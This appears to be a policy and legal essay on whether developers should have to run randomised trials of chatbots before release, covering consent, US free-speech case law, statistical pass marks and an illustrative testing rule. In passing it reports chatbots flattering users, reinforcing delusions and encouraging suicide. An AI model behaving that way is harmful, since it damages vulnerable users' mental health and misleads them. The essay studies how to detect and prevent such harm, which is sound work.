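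The 100 million users of an ordinary release also haven't consented more fully than trial participants would. They chose to use a chatbot, but nobody told them that its effects were unknown or offered them the old version. A trial can do both. Without a comparison group, the developer may never discover that its product caused the extra illness, since 70,000 of those users would have had symptoms anyway. A trial can also have a stopping rule, which sets in advance how much harm will end it. Without one, a release continues until somebody notices the harm and decides to act.

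These points are sound, but the conclusion depends on what would happen without the trial. If the developer would otherwise release the update to everyone, the trial is plainly better. Under a pre-release duty, though, the developer could not legally do that and would have to keep the old version, which exposes nobody to the new risk. The product's likely benefits therefore have to justify the trial. An update meant to improve replies to suicidal users could easily meet that standard, but one that only makes a companion more charming would have trouble.

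The argument also covers only versions that a developer wants to release. It doesn't justify building a harmful version to see what happens, or skipping consent when asking for it is feasible.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Many people do not accept that a test is the lesser wrong. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, each participant read one of three versions of a story about a hospital director who wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. The director either has the precautions printed on doctors' badges, puts them on posters, or assigns patients at random to one or the other to find out which works better. On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Health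 professionals reacted similarly.

In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy imposed on everyone made this complaint, although the patients had not consented to that either. Meyer and colleagues call this inconsistent.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each bad for 30%, but an experiment that assigns the two at random is objectionable to 60%. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios and estimated that people rated the experiments about the same as whichever policy they liked less (3.48 against 3.44). They also thought the descriptions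 in the other two scenarios made the experimenter look careless.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was lower than the average rating of each person's less-preferred policy. Still, while 44% ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37% ranked it best.

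Later results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis changed the wording slightly and recruited people in more countries. Of their seven studies, only an exact repetition of an earlier study found the aversion, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, still found that 28% to 57% of people rated a trial below both alternatives, but aversion was weakest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, plausibly because everybody knew that it was still unclear what worked.

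People's preferences can also differ when their choices have real consequences. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% picked an experiment as the morally most appropriate option. In a separate group whose choices could decide how the scheme treated 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. Some of that group could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data, but regulators also have a reason to want it.

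Developers can therefore probably manage public dislike of experiments, especially if they say openly that they do not know a product's effects. The research gives less support to experiments without consent. It mainly compares two policies that people would accept individually, and they would probably not accept hiding friends' happy posts. The same problem would arise in a chatbot trial if the developer already suspected that one version was harmful.

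### Children and people who have had psychosis

A trial that recruits only vulnerable people can be far smaller than a trial of the general population, and can harm fewer participants. In the earlier example, where a chatbot raised vulnerable people's risk of serious harm from 5% to 15%, the smaller trial would harm about 14 people, compared with 54 in the general trial. Recruiting at random from the general population would give none of those harmed any special care, though it feels fairer. Excluding vulnerable people would protect them during the trial, but they could still be harmed once the product went on sale.

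A past psychotic episode does not by itself make someone unable to consent. Researchers can check whether a person is able to consent by asking them to explain the risks in their own words. The harder problem is that the harm under study can take away that ability during the trial. Participants could agree at the start that, if they become ill, the research team may contact a named relative or clinician and end their use of the product, even if they object at the time.

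For children, researchers normally need a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, called assent. West Virginia University's *45 CFR 46* notes that the federal rules on this apply only to research backed by HHS or by agencies that choose to follow them, so they bind fewer studies than the Common Rule does. Under those rules, a study that offers a healthy child no direct benefit can generally pose only minimal risk, comparable to the risks of daily life. A regulator that considers companion chatbots dangerous enough to need a trial can hardly say they meet that standard, so it may have to begin with short, supervised sessions. Requiring parents' permission also raises a privacy problem, because a teenager may be confiding in the chatbot about those parents. Researchers should promise not to show parents the conversations unless someone is in danger.

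An independent monitoring board, like the one that followed the rotavirus trial, should see the results as they arrive. It could pause the trial of vulnerable people if, say, at least six of the first 40 chatbot users suffered serious harm. If the chatbot were harmless and the risk stayed at 5%, the board would pause about 1% of trials at this point. If the risk were 15%, it would pause 57%, and later checks could catch many of the rest. It would be even better to act before anyone is seriously ill, for example by having a clinician call any participant who stops sleeping.

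Supervision makes the test less realistic, because clinicians worry about people talking to a chatbot alone at three in the morning, not for half an hour in a clinic with a nurse next door. Researchers could start in the clinic and allow use at home only after the board had reviewed the first results. They could also let teenagers and people who have had psychosis help decide which risks are acceptable. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* recommends involving users in this way for experiments on platforms.

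Researchers can also take a product away from people who already use it. They randomly assign consenting users to stop for a month or carry on, so the study doesn't introduce anyone to the product. Meta's Project Mercury used this design. Those who carry on face the risk they had already chosen, but with someone checking on them.

A withdrawal study cannot test an unreleased product, though it can show whether an existing one is safe enough to serve as the reference for the next version. Its results can also mislead. Attached users may feel worse for the first weeks after losing a companion chatbot, which would make the chatbot look beneficial, and a delusion may persist long after someone stops using the chatbot that reinforced it. Stopping suddenly could harm someone who depends on the chatbot every night, so researchers would need to reduce use gradually and offer that person somebody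 else to talk to.

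## Whether free-speech law permits such a duty in the United States

Even if every participant consents, an American developer can argue that requiring a trial violates the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Drug companies cannot use this argument to avoid FDA approval, because a pill is not speech. But a social feed consists of people's posts and the platform's choices about which to show, a game tells a story, and a chatbot writes sentences. If courts count these as speech, a law that keeps them from the public until an official approves them will look like censorship to many judges.

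A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before it reaches anyone, for example by requiring an official's permission. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Compelled speech is anything the government forces a person or company to say, such as a warning label. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. Courts apply an easier test, called intermediate scrutiny, to laws that apply regardless of what is said, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night.

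### Film licences and violent games

Maryland once required cinemas to get every film approved by a state board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It allowed film licensing only under strict conditions. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected, for instance as obscenity. The censor must also quickly approve the film or go to court, and the court must decide promptly. In an earlier Maryland case the first court ruling had taken four months, which the justices considered far too slow.

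Drug approval reverses almost all of the *Freedman* conditions. The company has the burden of proof, the review can take many months, and a company that is refused must go to court itself. The Supreme Court is less strict about permits that have nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it let Chicago require permits for large gatherings in parks without the *Freedman* conditions because the city was not judging what anyone would say. A regulator who measured only users' sleep or loneliness could try to rely on that precedent.

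In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children by seven votes to two. It held that games are protected speech and that the state had to show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children. Most of the state's studies showed only correlation. Others measured slight effects just after play, such as whether children completed "explo_e" as "explode" or "explore". The state's expert admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects, and California did not restrict those.

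The evidence on flattering chatbots is better in one respect, because Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to them. But the effects found so far are either immediate or small, and a judge who applied *Brown* strictly might think them too weak to justify a ban. Applying the same standard to a testing duty would be circular, because the duty is meant to produce the evidence that would satisfy the judge. A state could reply that requiring a study restricts speech much less than banning a sale, and so should need less proof.

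The Supreme Court lets states restrict some material more heavily to protect children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. But states could already keep that material from children, and they have no such power over most chatbot conversations.

### *NetChoice v. Bonta*

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 contained something close to a pre-release duty. Before offering a new online service or feature that children were likely to use, a business had to report on eight possible sources of harm, including harmful content, harmful contacts and features designed to prolong use. It then had to plan how to reduce any risks before children gained access. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect.

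In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the state's assessment duty was probably unconstitutional. The judges objected that it forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject and to act as censors for the state. California argued that a company could assess the risk of exposure to harmful material without deciding which material was harmful. The judges disagreed, using the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more about them. They reasoned that the company could not say whether this was a risk without judging the content. The reports' confidentiality did not change their conclusion, because the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the speech.

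The duty probably failed strict scrutiny because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters and teaching parents to use them. The judges also cited the American Civil Liberties Union's warning that the duty would apply to online mental-health resources, news about school shootings and teenagers' posts about a break-up.

Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, predicted that the court's reasoning would help to invalidate other laws requiring risk assessments, including those for AI. The court called a similar worry misguided. It wrote that requiring companies to measure and disclose certain risks "might not create a problem", but it objected to this requirement's focus on disfavoured speech. It left open whether a narrower assessment of features that prolong children's use would survive a First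 Amendment challenge.

After a lower court blocked the whole Act, the case returned to the same Ninth Circuit judges, who lifted most of the block in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, meaning one to all of the law's uses at once, but had not shown how the law affected the full range of businesses it covers, from ride-hailing to ticket sales. The judges kept the block on several rules about children's data and manipulative design because the wording was too vague. Some of those rules depended on whether a practice was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. A law that banned "psychological harm" without defining it could fail for the same reason, so precise endpoints matter for constitutional as well as scientific reasons.

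The assessment duty was not part of the 2026 appeal and remained blocked. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* lists it among the provisions not in effect. NetChoice said it would keep trying to strike down the rest of the code, according to MLex's *NetChoice calls appeals court decision on Calif. kids' code 'a major victory'* (2026). No later ruling appears to have revived the duty as of early December 2026. Both appeals concerned preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders based on who is likely to win, so the courts have not issued a final ruling.

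### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a teenager's suicide. The developer asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds. It compared its AI characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). In May 2025 Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that the companies had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

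The title of Akin's article goes further than Judge Conway did. She declined to decide in the company's favour early in the case, but she did not rule that chatbots have no free-speech protection. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed her decision. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory.

People who doubt that the output is protected can cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority said that platforms generally have a right to choose which posts to show, but it did not decide whether that right covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that protection might weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, makes the choice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on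 her opinion in its analysis of SB 1119. It also adopted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that the government can stop an AI that is "operating on its own".

However, developers shape most commercial chatbots by writing instructions for them, training them towards a chosen personality and rejecting versions they dislike. The committee's analysis cites Eugene Volokh and co-authors, who accept that a model carefully shaped to reflect people's views may express those people's ideas. A testing duty could strengthen a developer's free-speech claim, because a company that has to adjust its chatbot's manner to pass the test makes more deliberate choices about what the chatbot says.

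Users also have rights, regardless of who or what is speaking. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that restricting a chatbot's output limits people's freedom to receive information. This may be the developers' strongest point, since it doesn't depend on treating a language model as a speaker. For example, an adult who asks a chatbot about suicide in philosophy has an interest in the answer even if no human wrote it.

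The question remains open in other courts. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over the free-speech defence in a federal case about a shooting at Florida State University. In July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit over allegedly false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A defamation case is only limited help in settling the question, because people can be liable for defamation even though their words are plainly speech.

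### Four duties, from the easiest to defend to the hardest

A duty to test a design feature, such as notifications, has the best chance in court. A developer could randomly assign users to get notifications at night or not, then compare their sleep, without judging the notifications' content. The Ninth Circuit left room for this kind of assessment. The strongest objection is that a notification is itself a message. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law's limits on notifications to children at night and during school, partly because the limits covered some companies' notifications and not others'. But those limits blocked messages, while a test would only measure their effects. A larger, practical drawback is that a test confined to features would miss flattery and encouragement of suicide, which lie in the words themselves.

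Requiring a company to keep private test records is somewhat harder to defend. The state can argue that the company need not show the records to anyone outside it, and that businesses already have to keep many kinds of records. The company can answer that the judges objected to the Design Code's reports even though those were confidential. Much would depend on whether the records contained measurements, such as "In the test group, 10% of users worsened by at least 5 points on the PHQ-9", or opinions, such as "our product poses a material risk to children". A law that prescribed the trial and its endpoints might therefore be safer from legal challenge than one that required each company to describe the dangers in its own way, even though it would be more intrusive in every other respect. The safest version would also leave out any duty to change what the chatbot says, since the judges objected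 to compulsory mitigation as well as to compulsory opinions.

Requiring developers to publish trial results would also compel them to speak to the public. Courts usually allow the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech, a rule from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A state would argue that trial results are like a list of ingredients, and developers would reply that whether chatbots cause depression is controversial. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A year later it blocked a California law that made social platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

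Cases about warning labels will show how far companies can take this argument. NetChoice is challenging such labels for social media in Minnesota, California and New York. It says the laws make companies act as "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports the same complaint about California's labels. Foster (2026) announced the New York suit on 13 November in *NetChoice Sues New York*. A table of results with its sample size and margin of error should be easier to defend than a label, because the company would be reporting its own findings rather than the state's conclusion.

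Approval before release faces by far the strongest objection, because it would be a prior restraint if the output is speech. Its defenders can say that the regulator would license a product, not a message, and that nobody can list in advance the sentences a chatbot will write. They can also cite Judge Conway's doubts and *Freedman*, which allowed licensing with safeguards. Opponents can reply that psychological harm from a chatbot often comes from what it says, so a regulator who refuses to approve a chatbot because it flatters people is judging content. They would add that a 12-week trial followed by a review would hold back speech for much longer than *Freedman* seems to allow.

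Under current law, courts would probably strike down an approval requirement for general-purpose chatbots if they treated the chatbots' output as fully protected speech. A state could improve its chances by setting a short deadline for review, allowing release if the regulator missed it, and requiring the regulator to prove its case to a judge before blocking a product. The regulator would then have less power than the FDA has over medicines.

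### Challenges to SB 1119 and other state laws

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 1119 in court as of early December 2026, though its main duties do not begin until July 2027. Like the Design Code, it requires operators to assess the risk of harm to children before release and then reduce it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) examined an early version of the bill and found its notices, limits on notifications and advertising rules acceptable. Its free-speech discussion did not cover the risk assessment, which is probably the part most open to challenge.

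California would have some good answers to a free-speech challenge. SB 1119 concerns a company's own product, whereas the Design Code made companies judge what other people had posted. Its definition of psychological harm is also narrower. But the harms still include those caused by a chatbot's words, and deciding whether psychological harm to a "reasonable child" is "severe" requires an opinion. If a court struck down the assessment, the rest of SB 1119 might survive, because the June version included a clause, which the Design Code lacked, meant to preserve the remaining provisions.

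Meta, TikTok and Google have already sued over another law in the same package, which takes effect in January and bars platforms from giving children under 16 features such as personalised feeds (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Johnson (2026), who advises Common Sense Media, is more hopeful about such rules in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, noting that the Ninth Circuit upheld an earlier California law on addictive feeds in September 2025. But that ruling mostly rejected a facial challenge, and left companies free to argue that the law was unconstitutional as applied to them.

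Florida's attorney general has asked a court for something close to a condition on release. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes a September 2026 request to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Such an order would at least come from a judge who had heard both sides, the procedure preferred under *Freedman*.

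### Federal attempts to override state laws

Even if a state duty survived a free-speech challenge, a conflicting federal law could still pre-empt (override) it. The companies suing over California's feed rules also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what others post, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. The lower court in the Design Code case thought NetChoice was unlikely to win on that ground, partly because the two sides had argued it so briefly. Section 230 would probably help a chatbot developer less than a social platform, because a chatbot generates its own replies.

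Some politicians want a much broader override of state laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with an exception for child safety. The exception did not protect laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could easily have argued that compulsory testing before release was such a burden. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

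President Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The draft was to exempt otherwise lawful state child-safety rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and as of early December 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed a general override.

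The order's child-safety exception applies to the proposed legislation and does not expressly limit the task force's lawsuits. It would also protect only part of the duty that clinicians and campaigners want. SB 1119 would probably qualify because it covers children, but a state law requiring developers to test whether chatbots trigger psychosis in adults would not.

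## The pass mark, the cost of delay and a worked example of a rule

Even if the courts upheld a testing duty, the law would have to set a pass mark before a regulator could act on a trial's results. Legislators could let a chatbot pass if tests detect no harm, if it is no worse than a reference, if its benefits outweigh its harms, or if it seriously harms no named group of users. A chatbot could pass one of these standards and fail another.

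### No detectable harm, or no worse than a reference

A company can meet a standard of "no detectable harm" by testing too few people to detect any. A rule can avoid this by requiring the developer to prove that any worsening compared with a reference is smaller than a stated limit, called the non-inferiority margin. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the product and the reference. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, the whole interval must lie on the acceptable side of that limit.

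Suppose the margin is 0.1 standard deviations on a depression questionnaire. A trial needs about 2,100 people in each group to give a harmless product a 90% chance of passing. If users score 0.03 standard deviations worse than the comparison group, the interval runs from 0.03 better to 0.09 worse, and the product passes. If they score 0.05 worse, the interval extends to 0.11 worse and the product fails, although the difference could easily be due to chance. With only 50 people in each group, a harmless product would pass about 7% of the time, so the developer has good reason to run a large trial.

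The European guideline gives no general rule for setting the margin. Companies must justify their choice on clinical and statistical grounds. The agency plans to replace the guideline with the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until May 2026. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers using this design to show that a drug works. There, the margin is an amount of benefit patients might lose, whereas for a chatbot it would be an amount of harm users might suffer.

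If scores follow a bell curve and 8% of people are above the threshold for serious depression, a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to 9.6%, or 160,000 more people among 10 million users. A regulator who found this unacceptable could halve the margin, but the trial would then need four times as many participants.

Utah's optional legal defence requires tests to ensure that a therapy chatbot poses "no greater risk" than a licensed therapist. The wording, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, allows no margin. If it were read as a statistical standard, a chatbot exactly as safe as a therapist would pass only about 2.5% of the time, however many people took part in the test. A chatbot would have to be safer than a therapist to have a good chance of passing.

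### Benefits and the Replika survey

The FDA judges medicines by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach that would credit a chatbot for helping people. The best-known evidence of such help is in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which reports a late 2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, unprompted, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The paper's summary describes this more mildly, as halting suicidal thoughts.

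About 23% of the other students said Replika had encouraged their relationships with people, and 8% said it had displaced those relationships.

These answers are worth taking seriously, but they cannot show how many lives Replika saved. The researchers recruited from a list of the app's users and excluded anyone who had used it for a month or less, so they would have missed people who quit early because it made them feel worse. They had no comparison group, and they warn of selection bias. Replika also had safeguards at the time. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and the app referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. In contrast, the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots gave an adequate response to a crisis.

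A developer that believes its product helps can test this quite cheaply if the benefit is large. The same review cites a randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot built to deliver therapy exercises, which found that depressive symptoms fell by 0.44 standard deviations after two weeks. A trial needs only about 80 people in each group to detect an effect that large.

Even good evidence leaves the moral problem of how to judge a product that helps some users and harms others. A chatbot might prevent 30 suicide attempts among lonely users and cause 10 among people prone to psychosis. If the regulator simply adds up benefits and harms, the chatbot passes because it prevents 20 attempts overall. But the people it harms gain nothing from the help it gives others, and a rule against serious harm to any named group would keep it off the market. A sensible compromise would be to approve it only if the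 developer can keep people prone to psychosis from using it or make it safe for them.

### Passing on average and failing a subgroup

Suppose a trial has 2,100 people in each group, including 210 with a history of depression. The chatbot worsens these people's scores by 0.3 standard deviations and improves everyone else's by 0.02. On average, its users do 0.01 standard deviations worse than the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 0.05 better to 0.07 worse, so the product passes comfortably. But among people with a history of depression, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.49 worse, which is entirely beyond the margin. If 10 million people used the product and the same share had a history of depression, a million would be in the group it harms.

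The EAGLES trial of drugs for quitting smoking shows how an average could hide such a pattern. Compared with the placebo, varenicline looked slightly safer for smokers without a psychiatric disorder and riskier for those with one. But the average rates of serious symptoms across the two halves of the trial were about 3.9% on varenicline and 3.7% on the placebo. Chance could explain the increase among those with a disorder, but if the trial had reported only the average, nobody would have had a reason to investigate that increase.

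A subgroup needs its own 2,100 people in each arm to meet the same margin. A wider margin for vulnerable people would cost less, but it would allow more harm to the people the rule is most meant to protect. It is better to name one or two groups and recruit enough of their members.

### An illustrative rule for a companion chatbot

The following rule is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. It applies to a new companion chatbot for adults that is expected to have 10 million users. The costs are rough estimates, assuming clinicians charge $150 an hour.

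| Stage | Who takes part | What it could detect | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 6,000 conversations, half of them about suicide | Known kinds of dangerous reply | 2 weeks | $0.1–0.2 million |
| Supervised study | 300 adults at higher risk | A rise in serious symptoms from 5% to 15% | 14 weeks | $0.9–1.8 million |
| Registered randomised trial | 10,500 adults | An average worsening of 0.1 standard deviations | 24 weeks | $1.6–4.2 million |
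| Staged release | 100,000 users, then 1 million | A doubling of signs of psychosis or mania | 16 weeks | $1–2 million |
| Surveillance | All users | Slow or very rare harm | Continuous | $0.5–1 million a year |

The chatbot passes the simulation if it never encourages suicide or supplies a method in 3,000 conversations on the subject. Passing would show, with 95% confidence, that it does either in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such conversations. Most of the cost is paying clinicians to check the automated grading.

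In the supervised study, half of the participants use the chatbot for eight weeks, at first in a clinic. The participants include people who have had psychosis. The study costs $3,000 to $6,000 per participant, mainly because clinicians interview everyone weekly and remain on call.

The randomised trial lasts 12 weeks, plus time for recruitment and analysis. Before it starts, the researchers register it by publishing their endpoints and methods. Half of the participants have a history of depression or anxiety. If a fifth of participants drop out, 2,100 people will still remain in each arm of each half. At $150 to $400 a person, this is the most expensive stage. The chatbot must meet the 0.1 margin in both halves, which a harmless product would do only about 81% of the time. Raising the 2,100 to 2,600 would increase this to about 90%, and a regulator should probably accept the extra cost to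 avoid rejecting so many safe products.

A harmful product is more likely to pass this kind of trial if the trial is run carelessly. Suppose the chatbot worsens its users' scores by 0.15 standard deviations. If a third of the people assigned to it never use it, and a fifth of the comparison group use something equally harmful, the measured difference will be only about 0.07. The researchers should therefore also report results for the participants who followed instructions, even though that comparison is no longer fully random.

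The staged release starts with 100,000 people on the full chatbot and 100,000 on a plain version without memory or emotional features. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, software would flag about 70 people in each group every week for possible signs of psychosis or mania. The release pauses if the full version has at least 30 more flagged people than the plain one in any week. A harmless product would trigger a pause in fewer than 1% of weeks, while one that doubled the rate would almost certainly trigger a pause in the first week. People may confide less in the plain version, so both groups also answer a short questionnaire. After eight weeks, the developer can admit a million people to the full version, and after eight more it can admit everyone except a small group that stays on the plain version for a year.

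The regulator assigns an accredited laboratory to run the simulation and both studies, and the developer pays through the regulator. The laboratory and the regulator see the individual data. An independent board sees the results as they arrive and can stop a study, while the developer sees only totals until the end. During the release, the developer runs the product and the laboratory checks the counts. The public gets the full table of results, including failures.

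For an ordinary update, the developer repeats the simulation, which takes about three days including clinicians' checks of the automated grading, and then releases the update to 100,000 users for a week, making about ten days in total. The developer must repeat the supervised study and the trial if it adds a voice, long-term memory or romantic role-play, or if simulated conversations with the new version show clearly more flattery or encouragement of dependence than those with the version that passed. It must also repeat the trial every two years. Admitting children would require separate studies of children. Urgent repairs can go out immediately, with the test results to follow.

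The whole process would cost about $4 million to $9 million in the first year, or 41 to 92 cents per expected user. The developer would wait about nine months before opening the system to the public.

### Who should run the tests?

A company can test its own chatbot fastest because it has the product, the staff and the logs. But it also chooses what to measure, and OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o did not test for flattery. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 42 state attorneys general later wrote to AI companies asking them to test for sycophantic and delusional replies before release. They also wanted companies to let outsiders evaluate unreleased systems and publish the results without company approval.

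Accredited outsiders are more independent, but less so if the company chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. The illustrative rule also requires random assignment and payment from a central fund, and a regulator could add checks by repeating some of the simulations.

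Industry groups doubt that enough qualified auditors exist. In *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argues that judging a product's effects on children is outside any auditing firm's expertise. It adds that companies have spent millions of dollars on audits under Europe's Digital Services Act. The objection about expertise is a good reason not to ask a general auditor whether a chatbot is emotionally harmful. But running a trial with a fixed questionnaire is a much narrower job, and universities and contract research firms already do it for medicines. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California signed bills on independent audits in 2026, so the pool of auditors may also grow.

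A chatbot regulator could leave most of the testing to laboratories and keep the power to repeat it. Running every test itself would remove the company's influence over the tester, but the regulator would need to hire clinicians and engineers, and releases would be delayed whenever its budget fell short. The FDA does not run most drug trials, and NHTSA does not certify cars but buys some to check that they meet its standards.

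### Is the harm serious, and can tests detect it?

The case for such a rule depends on four premises: chatbots can cause serious harm, tests can detect it before release, other pressures are too weak to prevent it, and the protection is worth the delay.

Nobody seriously disputes that some people have come to harm while using chatbots. JCOTS cites a New York Times count of more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, but that count doesn't show how often such crises occur or how many the chatbots caused. CalChamber says that even career researchers have not reached clear conclusions about technology's effects on users. That fairly describes the evidence on average effects, but a product can seriously harm a few people while barely changing the average, and the trials so far have been too small to detect such harm. This uncertainty supports cheap tests for most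 chatbots and expensive ones only for products designed to create attachment.

The second premise is only partly true. The illustrative trial could detect a modest rise in depression or loneliness within 12 weeks, but only about three of the 4,200 people using the chatbot would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A rule that relied on the trial alone would miss that harm. The staged release could detect it, but only by exposing some of the public to the risk. Neither the trial nor the staged release would detect a loss of social skills that took years to develop.

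Critics can also object that chatbots change faster than trials finish. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks, while the full process before release takes 40 weeks. The rule addresses this by requiring a new trial only when the design changes in a way likely to matter. This assumes that a finding about, say, long-term memory still applies after the underlying model improves, which researchers have not established. Repeating the trial every two years would provide some evidence on whether it does.

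### Would companies prevent the harm anyway?

Lawsuits and bad publicity have already changed some products. According to the Assembly committee, after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, and OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts. A supporter of the existing system could say that the companies acted without any regulator requiring a pre-release trial.

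But they acted after children had died, and lawsuits rarely address harm that is slow or spread across many people. JCOTS concluded from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for slow and widespread harm, but weaker for a chatbot that openly encourages suicide.

### Is the protection worth the delay?

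Drug regulators have faced this question for decades. In the 1970s, American critics argued that thousands of people were dying each year because the FDA was slow to approve beta blockers that European doctors already gave to heart patients. But doctors then discovered that practolol, a beta blocker already on sale in Britain, could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Europe's earlier approvals had probably saved some patients and injured others.

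The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to measure both errors. In 2008 they estimated that a 1992 law, which sped up reviews by charging drug companies fees, had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients faster access to drugs. Drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. This suggests that the FDA had been too slow. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, so rushing reviews can also cause harm.

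The balance for chatbots may be different. Suppose a harmful update would stay in use for two years before anyone traced the harm, and testing delays every update by nine months. If good updates help people as much each month as bad ones hurt them, testing is worthwhile only if more than about 27% of updates are harmful, which is a very high rate, even if the tests catch every harmful one. But if a typical good update helps only a tenth as much, because it mainly makes the chatbot more charming, the threshold falls below 4%. If benefits and harms are equal but the delay is only ten days, the threshold is a little over 1%. A full trial is therefore hard to justify for most updates and easier to justify for a new companion chatbot that offers mainly entertainment.

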